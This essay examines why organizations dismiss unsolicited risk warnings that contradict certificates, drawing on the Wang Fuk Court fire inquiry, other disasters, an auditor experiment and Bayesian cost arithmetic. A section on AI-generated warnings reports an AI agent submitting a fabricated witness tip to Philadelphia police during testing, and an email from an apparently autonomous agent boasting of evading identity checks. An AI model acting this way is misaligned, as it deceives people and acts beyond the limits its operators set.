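# Why organizations dismiss unsolicited risk warnings when a certified assessment says otherwise

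## Warnings, certificates and the choice a recipient faces

An unsolicited warning is a statement that a hazard exists, sent to an organization that did not ask for it. A certified assessment is a formal finding, by a party with the authority to make it, that something meets a stated standard. The two often conflict. For example, a tenant writes to the company that manages her building to say that the new wall panels look flammable, but the company has a laboratory certificate showing that the panels passed a fire test. Someone at the company now has to decide which to believe, probably in a few minutes and between other tasks. Organizations usually dismiss the warning, often rightly, since many warnings are mistaken. But they have also dismissed warnings that were true, and people have died as a result.

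Tenants, employees and outside researchers have sent warnings that contradict certificates for as long as certificates have existed. AI systems now produce such warnings too, and some of these reach a police force or a company without any person having written them.

### What counts as a warning and what counts as a certificate

Unsolicited risk warnings arise in everyday situations. A resident emails a landlord about a smell of gas, or complains to officials about the netting on a scaffold, as residents of the Hong Kong estate Wang Fuk Court did before the fire there in November 2025. A security researcher tells a software company that its login page leaks passwords. A nurse tells hospital managers that an infusion pump delivers the wrong dose. Her warning is unsolicited even though she works for the hospital, because nobody commissioned her opinion of the pump, whereas a consultant's paid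 report on the same pump would be solicited.

The definition must include mistaken and malicious warnings as well as true ones, because nobody can tell them apart when they arrive.

The recipient is the organization, or the person inside it, that gets the warning and can act on it. A clerk who opens the letter but can only pass it along is an intermediary, and the warning may get no further.

Certified assessments include more than documents called certificates. A laboratory burns a sample of cladding and certifies that it met a named standard. An outside accounting firm examines a company's books and gives its opinion that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. A regulator grants a chemical plant a licence to operate. In each case a party with recognized authority has compared something with a standard and put its name to the result.

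Standards bodies use a narrower vocabulary. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines "attestation" as issuing a statement that a thing has been shown to fulfil specified requirements, according to the wording reproduced in *Attestation* by Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association. Certification is attestation by a third party, meaning a body that neither supplies the thing nor uses it. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, a former international association for accreditation, lists quality management and environmental management certificates as the most familiar examples and mentions similar schemes for information security and food safety. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product issues a declaration instead. Gaia-X's *Certification* excludes only accreditation, in which a higher body vouches for the certifier. "Certified assessment" is a looser term than any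 of these and also covers audit opinions and licences, because recipients rely on them in the same way.

In the official wording, the certifier attests that "specified requirements" have been met, and whether those requirements amount to safety depends on who specified them and for what. The standard also includes a note that this assurance does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. When ISO (2020) revised the vocabulary, it added entries for impartiality, independence and expiry, all of which a person who doubted a certificate would want to ask about.

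### How an AI-generated warning arrives

An AI-generated warning is one whose content an AI system produced, whoever sends it. It can reach a recipient by three routes, which differ in how much people check it before it arrives and whether anyone will answer questions afterwards.

In the most familiar case, a person passes on what an AI found. A programmer runs a language model over the source code of a widely used program, the model flags a line where an attacker could break in, and the programmer emails the volunteer who maintains the program. The programmer may have spent two days confirming the flaw or may have just pasted in the model's output. The two emails can look much alike to the maintainer, who can at least write back to the sender.

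An AI developer can also report what its own system flags. *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, describes one case. A financial analyst in Florida threatened, in conversations with ChatGPT, to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's automated safety system flagged the conversations and sent them to human reviewers, and OpenAI then reported them to the FBI. The FBI gave the records to the county sheriff's office about six days before the man's arrest in May 2026. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a similar report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The user, also a Florida resident, faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

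A company vouches for a warning of this sort, and in the analyst's case a human reviewer had seen it before it went out. The value of that review depends on how many reviewers there are. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group unable to keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages.

In the newest route, an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account, sends the message on its own. In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved murders at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch, but there was no witness. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was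 generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The Philadelphia tip is only loosely a warning, since the page invites tips from the public and the murder had already happened. It is relevant here because of how it was sent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

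Other examples of agents writing on their own are harder to confirm. The security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails he had received. One of them, reproduced in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026), opens with its writer claiming to be an autonomous Claude instance. The writer said it had a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10, and reported that identity checks had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours". Nothing in the email proves that no human was involved. Schneier found the pair "vaguely coherent" and remarked that people send him much the same thing. He is also not a recipient in the strict sense, because he does not run the identity checks and could not fix them. The evidence is weaker still for a user's unconfirmed claim, reported in Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent,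 sparking outrage online* (2026), that ChatGPT wrote to the FBI from a linked Gmail account.

A warning about an AI system differs from a warning generated by one. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of what it called "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models. Those notices are clearly unsolicited warnings, but whether they are AI-generated depends on whether people or software worked out what the agents had done.

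None of the officers in the police cases held a certificate that the suspect was harmless. They had only the ordinary presumption that most people who say violent things do not act on them. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how recipients treat an AI-generated warning that arrives alone than of how they treat one that contradicts an official finding.

### Four options, and who pays for a mistake

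Go back to the tenant and the wall panels. The management company has roughly four things it can do.

The organization can ignore the sender, which takes no effort and doesn't require a decision. The Philadelphia police told ABC News that the false tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, and officials did not explain why. A person may have judged it worthless, or a filter may have caught it before anyone read it, but either way the sender of a true warning would also have received no reply.

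The company can reply to the tenant with the certificate. This is courteous, quick and easy to defend to a superior, and it closes the correspondence. But it brings in no new information, because the company knew about the certificate before she wrote. If her point is that the panels on the wall are not the ones the laboratory tested, sending her the laboratory's findings does not address it.

The recipient can run a deciding check, a cheap test whose result would show whether the warning or the certificate is right. For example, it can have a piece cut from an installed panel and burned. In the ChatGPT case, 虎嗅网 reports that the sheriff's detectives compared the chat logs with screenshots of the text messages the man had sent directly to his former girlfriend. They therefore did not have to take OpenAI's word. Such a check is not always available, and a test can't settle the question if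 it could give the same result whether or not the hazard is real, even if it looks official.

The recipient can also stop the activity by halting the building work, taking the panels down or moving people out. This protects the tenants soonest but costs the most if the tenant who gave the warning is wrong. Stopping before checking can make sense when the harm would be sudden and the check takes a week.

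If the company dismisses a true warning, it leaves the tenants in a building whose panels could catch fire. The company may suffer later through lawsuits or bad press, but only if the hazard causes damage and someone traces it back to the company. If it acts on a false warning, the company suffers immediately. It has to pay for laboratory tests and an idle contractor, and make an awkward call to the supplier whose certificate it has questioned. Even a competent, well-meaning manager who considers only the consequences for the company will therefore dismiss more warnings than the tenants would want.

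This does not apply to every recipient. If police ignore a true report of a threat, the intended victim suffers, and if they act on a false one, the person reported may be searched or spend a night in a cell. Most of the harm from either mistake falls on people outside the police force, so there is no reason to expect police to err in the same direction as a property manager.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

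How much attention a warning deserves depends on three quantities that statisticians and engineers use for any alarm. Among a city's buildings with certified scaffold netting, the *base rate* is the share whose netting would burn, whether or not anyone has complained. The *hit rate* is the share of those dangerous buildings from which someone sends a warning. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of the safe buildings from which someone sends a warning.

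| | The hazard is real | There is no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **A warning arrives** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning arrives** | Miss | Correct silence |

A recipient of a warning knows that the case is in the top row, but not whether it is a hit or a false alarm. Both of the serious mistakes happen in that row, when the recipient dismisses a hit or acts on a false alarm. The bottom row, where there is no warning, matters too. A manager who has heard no complaints may be running a safe building or an unsafe one that nobody has checked.

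A high hit rate alone does not make a warning informative. A neighbour who complains about every scaffold in the city will catch every dangerous one, but his letters don't help the recipient tell which ones are dangerous. A warning is more informative the further its hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate, and the likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first by the second. The base rate also matters, and it depends on which scaffolds are counted. If certification works, netting that burns is rarer among certified scaffolds than among scaffolds in general, so a recipient who holds a certificate can reasonably start from the lower rate. That starting point is not justified if certificates are easy to forge.

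In practice, recipients seldom know any of these numbers, and senders seldom supply them. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The count gives only the total for the top row of the table, without separating real threats from false alarms. Calculating the false-alarm rate would require knowing how many of the people reported had never posed a threat and how many harmless users there were in total. The hit rate is even harder to calculate because it depends on how many dangerous users nobody flagged.

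### What disaster inquiries leave out

Much of what we know about dismissed warnings comes from public inquiries into disasters. Inquiries are very good evidence on some questions because they can compel witnesses and obtain internal emails. They can establish who received a warning and when, what the recipients did with it, and whether an inexpensive test would have settled the matter.

A disaster inquiry cannot establish how often similar warnings were wrong. It starts with a fire or a collapse and works backwards, so any warning it finds about the cause is one that came true. Suppose a building authority dismissed a thousand complaints about scaffolds over ten years and one of those scaffolds burned. The inquiry would cover only the complaint about that scaffold. The other 999 may have been groundless, or some may have described real hazards that never caused a fire. Inquiries also miss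 correct warnings that people heeded, because no disaster followed. Someone who read only inquiry reports would conclude that warnings are nearly always right and that recipients nearly always ignore them, but the reports cannot support either conclusion.

A second distortion is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how predictable it was. After a fire, the one email that mentioned the netting stands out, and it is hard to read it as the manager did, among forty others about noise, dust and parking. An inquiry can partly correct for this by looking at the rest of the inbox. The fairer test of the manager is whether an available check would have been worth running, given the information at the time, the cost of the check and what was at stake.

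The record of AI-generated warnings also has gaps. A referral that leads to a felony charge leaves a court file for reporters to find, but a case that an officer closes usually leaves nothing public. The false tip in Philadelphia went unheeded, and the police did not know it existed until Anthropic told them on 7 October 2026. Anthropic had found it only on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. If the company had not searched its own records, no one would have counted the tip.

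To measure how often dismissed warnings are wrong, researchers need records of every warning, including those that led to nothing. Hospitals log the alarms on their monitors, companies with employee hotlines log the reports they receive, and some software projects keep a public queue of every reported flaw.

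## What a certificate covers and how it comes to stand for more

An assessor answers a narrow question, and the sender of a warning may have asked a different one. A recipient who answers the warning with a certificate usually believes that the certificate settles the matter, and sometimes it does. But a laboratory that burns a strip of scaffold netting learns only how that strip behaved on that day under one test. By the time an official quotes the result to a worried resident, it has often become a statement that the building is safe.

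### Sample, date, standard and part

Testing how netting reacts to fire means burning it, so a laboratory tests a few pieces and everyone else assumes that the rest would behave the same way. The reliability of that assumption depends on how many pieces the laboratory received and who picked them. The Hong Kong Buildings Department's *Fire Retardant Performance of Protective Nets, Screens, Tarpaulins and Plastic Sheeting* (December 2025) requires at least 32 samples from a delivery of 501 to 1,200 rolls, with no more than one from any roll.

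Suppose that a tenth of the rolls contain no fire retardant. The chance that 32 random samples all come from good rolls is 0.9 to the 32nd power, or about 3%. With a single sample, the chance is 90%. If only one roll in fifty is bad, 32 samples will miss every bad roll about half the time. These figures hold only if the samples are random, and a supplier who knows which rolls are good can send samples from those.

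A certificate can also become out of date. The Buildings Department warns that netting can lose its fire resistance over time or through work on the site, and it now requires a new test at least every 12 months. If a contractor replaces the netting but keeps the old paperwork, the certificate describes material that is no longer there.

Netting that meets the official standard can still burn, because "flame-retardant" netting is only supposed to slow the spread of a fire. Au and Cheung's *Post test finds Hong Kong scaffold net sample igniting* describes a laboratory test that the South China Morning Post commissioned on netting from several estates. One sample gave off flaming droplets and started a fire even though it passed the standard. An inspector holding a certificate for that net could truthfully have told a resident that it complied, but would have been wrong to tell her that it was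 nothing to worry about.

Finally, a certificate for one part of a building covers only that part. How a fire develops depends on the netting, whatever is fixed to the windows, whether the stairwells keep smoke out and whether the alarms ring. An assessor hired to inspect the netting may never check the rest.

A narrow finding can come to stand for more than it covers without anyone lying. The laboratory reports on its samples. The supplier sends that report out with every roll, and the contractor files it under the name of the site. An inspector notes that the netting has a certificate, and the official who answers the complaint may have only the inspector's note to go on. Each of them shortens what the last one wrote, usually leaving out which sample was tested and when. The wider the gap between what was tested and what the certificate is taken to cover, the less it should lower the recipient's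 estimate of the danger.

Some certificates are fake and cheap to buy. Sing Tao Daily reporters posing as construction buyers found sellers in mainland China offering made-up test reports for scaffold nets at 300 to 800 yuan, with no sample needed. According to The Standard's *Fake scaffold safety reports sold online for HK338 after Tai Po fire*, one seller put the price of a genuine test at about 6,000 yuan.

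### The complaints at Wang Fuk Court

All of these problems occurred at Wang Fuk Court, an eight-tower estate in Hong Kong's Tai Po district where about 4,600 people lived. In January 2024 the contractor Prestige Construction & Engineering won a HK$330 million contract to renovate it. Workers put up bamboo scaffolding around the towers, hung green netting over it and covered the apartment windows with foam boards.

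In September 2024 residents complained to the Labour Department, which enforces safety rules on building sites. Among their concerns was that the netting might be flammable (Insurance Journal, 2025). In its first reply, which The Standard dates to 4 October, the department said that the nets were there to limit where falling objects could land, and that the regulations it enforced set no flame-retardant standard for them. It was wrong about the regulations. Lam Sau-ching, the officer who sent the reply, later conceded to the inquiry that the law did cover fire resistance, according to RTHK's *Officials 'failed to spot Wang Fuk netting mismatch'* (2026).

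After the complainant wrote back to object, the department looked into it, decided its reply had been unclear, and sent another on 4 December. This time it told the complainant that staff had reviewed the netting's certificates during inspections, and that a related document showed the netting met the code of practice for bamboo scaffolds. Prestige had supplied the certificates, which dated from January 2024.

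The correspondence became notorious after the fire because the department had described the fire risk as "relatively low". The department has since explained that it meant only that nobody was welding or doing other hot work on the outside walls. The officer may well have meant that, but it was a poor answer, because the residents had asked whether the netting would burn and the department told them that nothing was likely to set it alight. Residents were also complaining that workers smoked on the scaffolding.

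Complaints about the foam boards were handled worse, since officials did not even have a certificate to quote. In the same month, a resident who had done some informal testing reported through the government hotline that the boards caught fire easily. According to The Standard's *Residents warnings on foam panel risks spotlighted*, fire officers visited, confirmed that the boards were there, concluded that they were outside their jurisdiction and told the complainant so. The inquiry also heard a recording of a call from that September, in which a resident of one of the towers reported that workers had sealed windows with large amounts of polystyrene (Wu, 2026, *Tai Po fire inquiry*). The call taker answered that the Fire Services Department had no specific measures for this, and she or he did not pass the complaint on.

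Another resident's complaint about the foam passed through more offices and also failed. The Standard's *Complaints deemed unjustified months before Wang Fuk Court fire inquiry hears* traces it from the hotline to the Buildings Department's inspection scheme, then to the Independent Checking Unit, a Housing Bureau team that supervises building work in subsidized estates. The unit sent it to the Labour Department on the grounds that it concerned scaffolding. Labour inspectors went to the estate, found the scaffolding intact and ruled the complaint invalid. Lam then told the checking unit in writing that the case was closed, but listed other matters for it to follow up, including whether the netting was flame-retardant. The resident received no advice about the foam.

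Officials described the divisions of responsibility as follows in testimony reported by Wu, The Standard and HKFP's *Buildings Department did not conduct flame tests*.

| Body | What its officials regarded as outside their remit |
|---|---|
| Fire Services Department | Netting, foam boards, blocked escape stairs and smoking on site |
| Labour Department | Foam boards |
| Independent Checking Unit | Foam boards, as "temporary" materials |
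| Buildings Department | The estate as a whole, as subsidized housing |

RTHK's *FSD vows better handling of fire safety complaints* (2026) reports that Michael Yung, an assistant director of fire services, agreed with the inquiry's lead counsel, Victor Dawes, that none of the residents' fire concerns fell to his department. Yung also admitted that the division of labour among departments was not written down. A colleague explained that if a call suggested a breach of the fire service regulations, staff logged it as a complaint and someone inspected. Otherwise they logged it as an inquiry, which the department did not usually follow up. A resident who reported a serious hazard that the regulations did not cover would therefore usually get no follow-up.

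The checking unit considered the boards temporary, which is hard to reconcile with their staying up for more than a year. Officials claimed that a building consultant had supported the use of foam, but the consultant did not remember being asked. Apparently none of the officials had held a flame to a board to see whether it burned, and they had no record of any test or certificate for the boards.

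Residents sent the Labour Department photographs of workers smoking on the scaffolding. Inspectors found cigarette butts but could not tell who had dropped them, so the department ruled the complaint "not justified". Lee Shu-wun, a barrister for the inquiry, objected that this showed only that the department had failed to collect evidence, and Lam agreed. Someone reading the file later would take "not justified" to mean that there was no hazard, although the inspectors had established only that nobody was smoking while they were there.

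Typhoons damaged the netting in 2025, and Prestige was supposed to put up new material. In November, the month of the fire, Labour Department officials asked Prestige for its certificates. Prestige sent the old ones from January 2024, which almost certainly did not cover netting bought in 2025. The officials accepted them without comparing them with what they already had. Lam agreed that checking the documents more carefully could have exposed the problem.

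The netting had also failed a crude test, shown to the inquiry in a video that TVB News' *Wang Fuk Court hearing revealed Housing Bureau failed to follow up* (2026) describes. Someone sets fire to a piece of the estate's netting, and it burns for 15 seconds until someone puts it out by hand. Ku Siu-ping, a senior surveyor in the Housing Bureau, admitted the bureau had not followed this up. He stressed that later tests had indicated the net could not burn, and said the bureau had relied on certificates. Under questioning, he admitted he had since learned the certificate was fake.

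Ku's later tests may have been honest. After the fire, investigators found untreated netting mixed with other netting on the estate, so one piece could pass even if another from a few metres away burned. The conflicting results were a reason to take more samples, but the bureau gave more weight to the reassuring result and the certificate than to the alarming result.

China Daily (2026) reports that another resident, a man named Kong, began complaining through the hotline in September 2025. The checking unit visited in late October and told him it had found only minor problems, such as holes in the netting. He complained again, and on 24 November the unit replied that it would follow up.

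### The fire and the inquiry

The fire started two days later, on the afternoon of 26 November 2025, on a flat roof where rubbish had collected at the foot of one tower. A cigarette was the likely cause. Apps (2026), in *It could send several hundred people to their deaths*, reconstructs the timing from the inquiry's report. A camera recorded faint smoke at 2.33 pm, and a resident phoned the fire service at 2.50. At about 2.58 the netting caught, and flames reached the roof of the tower in less than a minute. The netting in that corner was a paler green than the rest, and slightly cheaper because it contained no fire retardant. Even a genuine certificate for the darker netting would have been no guide to how the paler netting would burn.

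Seven of the eight towers burned and 168 people died, most of them from smoke. ABC News' *Hong Kong's housing minister resigns after fire investigation finds inadequate oversight* (2026) explains why so many could not get away. Workers had replaced some stairwell windows with movable boards to climb in and out, and smoke poured through the gaps into the escape routes. The alarm system was off, and the foam boards hid the flames from people inside. One man had to phone his parents to tell them their building was on fire. Even a perfect certificate for the netting would not have covered any of these problems.

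A judge-led committee held 30 hearings with 80 witnesses and reviewed more than a million files and submissions, although critics pointed out that it lacked the powers of a full statutory inquiry. The government published the committee's report of more than 1,000 pages on 29 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026), the committee found that no department had taken effective responsibility for the fire safety issues and that complaints "fell into a vacuum". It held four government bodies partly responsible but mainly blamed Prestige and the project's consultant, Will Power Architects.

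The main dispute in the closing arguments was how to divide that blame. In July, Jenkin Suen, representing the government, attributed the fire to the "deceit, inaction and deliberate omission" of contractors who had exploited a system built on trust (Wong, 2026, *Deceitful firms mostly to blame for deadly Tai Po blaze*). He conceded that officials had relied too heavily on self-regulation by professionals and had communicated poorly. But he argued that these weaknesses were not the primary cause, and that the rules were light because the public had long asked for less red tape and lower costs. A day later, Dawes, summing up for the committee, argued that the evidence suggested the tragedy was preventable and that the government had an undeniable duty to regulate (TVB News, 2026, *Victor Dawes points out Wang Fuk maintenance loopholes at all levels*).

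The committee agreed with Suen that the private firms had deceived the regulators. It called Prestige and Will Power "the main culprits", and described registered professionals who did no substantive work and lent their names to official forms for a fee. But it did not accept that this excused anyone, and wrote that the "deception succeeded because the regulators' own practices enabled it".

The committee has the stronger argument, at least for anyone deciding how to treat the next warning. Murphy Yuen, the Labour Department's chief occupational safety officer, testified that officials could do little about a contractor set on lying, but that they could telephone a laboratory if a certificate looked suspicious. Such a call can expose a forgery. The Star's *Scaffolding nets removed across Hong Kong* (2025) reports that contractors at two other Hong Kong estates with netting from the same manufacturer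 named a testing centre in Beijing and a laboratory in Shandong as the sources of their safety reports. The Beijing centre denied having issued one, and the laboratory's contact number was invalid. But a good forgery doesn't look suspicious, so officials need some other reason to call, and a resident's complaint that the netting burns is about as good a reason as they will get.

Testing the netting would have been better still, because a phone call cannot reveal that a genuine certificate belongs to different netting. Thirty-two tests would have cost less than a thousandth of the renovation contract, at the price the seller of fake reports quoted for a real test. Yet Karen Cheung, a Buildings Department official, told the inquiry that her department had never tested scaffold nets and relied mainly on contractors' certificates.

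The Labour Department counted 16 inspections of the estate between July 2024 and November 2025, which led to six improvement notices and three prosecutions, all for unsafe work at height. Because the inspectors were looking for one kind of danger, their frequent visits gave no assurance about others.

Lau Fu-kwok, the checking unit's former head, testified that its oversight had depended mainly on complaints from the public and self-discipline among contractors, and that this had "felt sufficient" at the time, according to The Standard's *Inspection unit relied on complaints and self regulation before Tai Po fire*. Yet when residents did report that contractors were breaking the rules, the unit relied on documents from the contractor. Lau also said the unit had missed the stairwell openings because nobody had complained about them, but HKFP lists the boards that replaced stairwell windows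 among the things residents had complained to the authorities about.

### What changed afterwards

The netting rules changed first. Under the December 2025 requirements, a contractor must have a third party, such as a representative of the owners, set a random sampling method, and must film the sampling. A government-designated laboratory tests the samples and sends a digitally signed report to the Buildings Department, whether the netting passes or fails. If one sample fails, the contractor cannot use any of the delivery. Department officers also pick projects at random and send samples of the hung netting to government laboratories. Replacement netting needs its own tests.

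These rules address forgery and the problems with the sample and the date. They also help residents directly by requiring the contractor to display the test report where residents can read it. But at least one flammable net has passed the standard itself, which the rules do not address.

The Fire Services Department now asks callers for consent and passes their complaints to the responsible department. Yung added that if staff cannot find one, deputy directors will raise the matter with other departments' management. John Lee, Hong Kong's leader, announced broader reforms with the report, including an overhaul of the complaint mechanism, a central data system and a ban on bid-rigging in building maintenance, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong reveals findings of probe into deadly residential fire* (2026). Lee apologized, and the housing secretary resigned, although the government found no personal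 wrongdoing by her. Prosecutors have brought at least 25 criminal charges, including manslaughter, against Prestige, Will Power and seven individuals. In September 2026 the Buildings Department filed 259 charges of its own over defective materials and poor supervision, according to CNA's *Hong Kong’s Buildings Department files 259 charges over repair works* (2026).

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

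A certificate can mislead without fraud as plain as a forged test report. A qualified assessor may have visited the right structure recently and still reached the finding the client wanted.

The rooftop car park at the Algo Centre Mall in Elliot Lake, Ontario, had leaked since the mall opened around 1980, and shoppers and tenants complained about the water for decades. The water carried salt from the cars down to the steel, which slowly rusted. In April 2012 an engineer, Robert Wood, inspected the building for its owner and judged it structurally sound. On 23 June a rusted connection between a beam and a column gave way, and part of the car park fell into the mall, killing two women. Wood had inspected the building only visually, and he admitted to Paul Bélanger's public inquiry, which reported in 2014, that he had altered his report at the owner's request to remove evidence of the leaks.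 A court later acquitted him of criminal negligence.

The complaints were about water, and the owner had asked the engineer to remove references to water from that report. A recipient who compared the report with the complaints could have noticed that it did not address them. Still, anyone who read the report in May 2012 would have thought it excellent evidence, since it was only weeks old and was about the whole structure.

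The Brumadinho dam, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, held back waste from an iron mine owned by Vale. It collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company paid by Vale, had declared the dam stable twice in 2018. Engineers express stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength of the slope divided by the load on it. A slope fails when the factor falls below 1. For the kind of sudden failure that later occurred, TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated 1.09, below the minimum of 1.3 recommended by experts advising Vale. The engineers signed anyway, arguing that a lower threshold was acceptable. Months earlier, one of them had predicted in an email, which investigators later obtained, that Vale would press them over whether they would sign if the dam did not pass. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

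The declaration was misleading because it described the dam as "stable" without saying that the calculation left a margin of 9%. Checking the date and signature would not have revealed this. Somebody who received only the declaration could not tell this dam from one with a safety factor of 2, but anybody who asked for the number would have known at once that the result needed discussion.

Two disasters cannot show how often payment biases an assessor's findings. Clients choose and pay their assessors almost everywhere, including the auditors of company accounts such as Wirecard's, and most structures that client-paid assessors approve do not collapse. An experiment would settle the question if some assessors worked for the client, others did not, and someone independently measured the truth in both groups. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran such an experiment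 in the Indian state of Gujarat and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, the researchers changed these rules for about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whose fee was set in advance and came from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements soon afterwards at a random selection of factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other factories continued under the old rules.

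Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors had made up passing numbers.

On these figures, 59 of every 100 factories were over the limit, and auditors passed 93 of the 100. Even if all 7 that failed were over the limit, 52 of the 93 that passed were over it too, or 56%. So a regulator should have thought a factory 59% likely to be over the limit before seeing its audit, and at least 56% likely after seeing a clean one. The certificate was almost no evidence of compliance, although it came from a qualified person who was supposed to have visited the site with instruments.

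Under the new rules, auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful where the new rules applied, so recruiting more honest people cannot explain the change. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Presumably they had no reason to clean up while they could buy a passing result.

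We cannot tell from the trial which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The 59% figure also cannot be assumed to hold for scaffold nets or dams. Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where everyone seems to have known what the customer wanted, and certifiers with a reputation to lose may behave better. But the result does show that a licence does not ensure that an outside assessor will report the instrument readings accurately, whoever is paying. Hong Kong's new netting rules make testing only partly independent of the contractor. The government approves the laboratories and repeats some of the tests, but the contractor still arranges the sampling and can choose among the approved laboratories.

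### Questions to ask before answering a warning with a certificate

Recipients need not disregard certificates because of this, and they can check most of what they need to in a few minutes with the document and a telephone.

- Does the certificate cover the thing that the warning is about? A certificate for netting is no answer to a complaint about foam boards, and a certificate for one delivery of netting is no answer to a complaint about another.
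- How many samples did the assessor test, and who chose them?
- When was the assessment, and has anyone replaced, repaired or altered anything since? If the certificate is older than the material, it belongs to something else.
- What did the thing have to do to pass, and by how much did it pass? The recipient should ask for the measurement as well as the verdict.
- Will the issuer confirm that the certificate is genuine? The recipient should look up the issuer's telephone number independently, since a forger can print any number on a certificate.
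- Who chose the assessor, who paid, and did the client see or change the report before it was final?
- Did the assessor know about the problem that the sender describes? If not, the recipient can send the warning to the assessor and ask whether it would change the finding.
- Is there a deciding check that does not depend on the honesty of whoever supplied the certificate? For the netting at Wang Fuk Court it would have been to cut pieces from several parts of each tower and have a laboratory burn them.

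## When it is reasonable to discount a warning

A certificate may be genuine, recent and about the right panels, and the tenant who contradicts it may be mistaken. A manager has better reason to doubt her than the disasters suggest, and some simple arithmetic shows how strong that reason is and when it no longer holds.

### Combining a certificate with a warning

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that a hazard is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

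*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio*

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies the odds by 20, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them alone.

Suppose a company has many sites, 2% of which have dangerous wall panels. Certifiers pass 95% of the sound sites and 30% of the hazardous ones, so a certificate has a likelihood ratio of 30/95, or about 0.32. If a site is certified, the odds that it is hazardous fall from 1:49 to about 1:155, a 0.64% chance. Tenants send warnings from 60% of hazardous sites and 3% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 20, so a tenant's warning about a certified site raises the odds to about 1:7.8, an 11% chance.

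A manager who thinks a tenant's warning is probably wrong is correct, even though tenants at hazardous sites are twenty times as likely to write as tenants at sound ones. Of 1,000 certified sites, about six are hazardous, and tenants write from four of those and from about 30 of the sound ones. Only four of the roughly 34 sites that produce a warning are therefore hazardous.

### What each response costs

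An 11% chance of a hazard may or may not be enough to act on. Suppose that dangerous panels, if nobody deals with them, will sooner or later cause a fire that costs $5 million, including the tenants' losses. Acting is worthwhile when the probability multiplied by the loss averted comes to more than the cost of acting. In other words:

*act if probability of hazard > cost of acting ÷ loss averted*

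Closing the site costs $1 million, so it is better than doing nothing only if the probability that the warning is right exceeds 20%. A laboratory burn test on a piece of panel costs $10,000 and is worth doing above 0.2%, or above 0.25% if the company counts the $1 million it will spend on closure if the panel fails. At 11%, the manager should have the panel tested rather than dismiss the letter or close the site.

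Doctors deciding whether to treat a possible illness have the same problem. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. When the test is inexpensive and reliable, the range in between is wide. In the panel example it runs from 0.25% to 99%, because a manager who can find out for $10,000 whether she needs to spend a million should skip the check only if she is almost certain either way. The 20% figure matters when no check can be done in time.

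The table gives the average cost of each response over many such cases, assuming that the check never errs and that its result arrives before any fire.

| Situation | Chance of hazard | Ignore | Check, then close if needed | Close at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 11% | $571,000 | $124,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Certificate never tested this defect | 29% | $1,449,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
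| Tenants write from 30% of sound sites | 1.3% | $64,000 | $23,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hazard at only 1 site in 10,000 | 0.06% | $3,200 | $10,600 | $1,000,000 |

If the certifier never tested the panels for fire, the certificate has no bearing on the letter. The manager then has to start from the 2% for sites in general, and the letter raises her estimate to 29%. A quick check is still the cheapest response, but if she cannot get one, closure is justified at 29%, though it was not at 11%.

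If tenants at sound sites wrote ten times as often, a check would still be worth its cost on average, but 1,000 certified sites would produce about 300 warnings a year instead of 34. A company with money for 50 checks could have investigated all 34. If it picked 50 of the 300 at random, it would find, on average, fewer than one of the four hazardous sites that tenants had warned it about. Unless somebody found a cheap way to sort the warnings, most of the true ones would go unchecked even though nobody had behaved unreasonably.

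In the last row, the manager should dismiss the letter without checking. The tenant is as reliable as before, but the hazard is so rare that a check costs about three times the expected loss from ignoring the letter.

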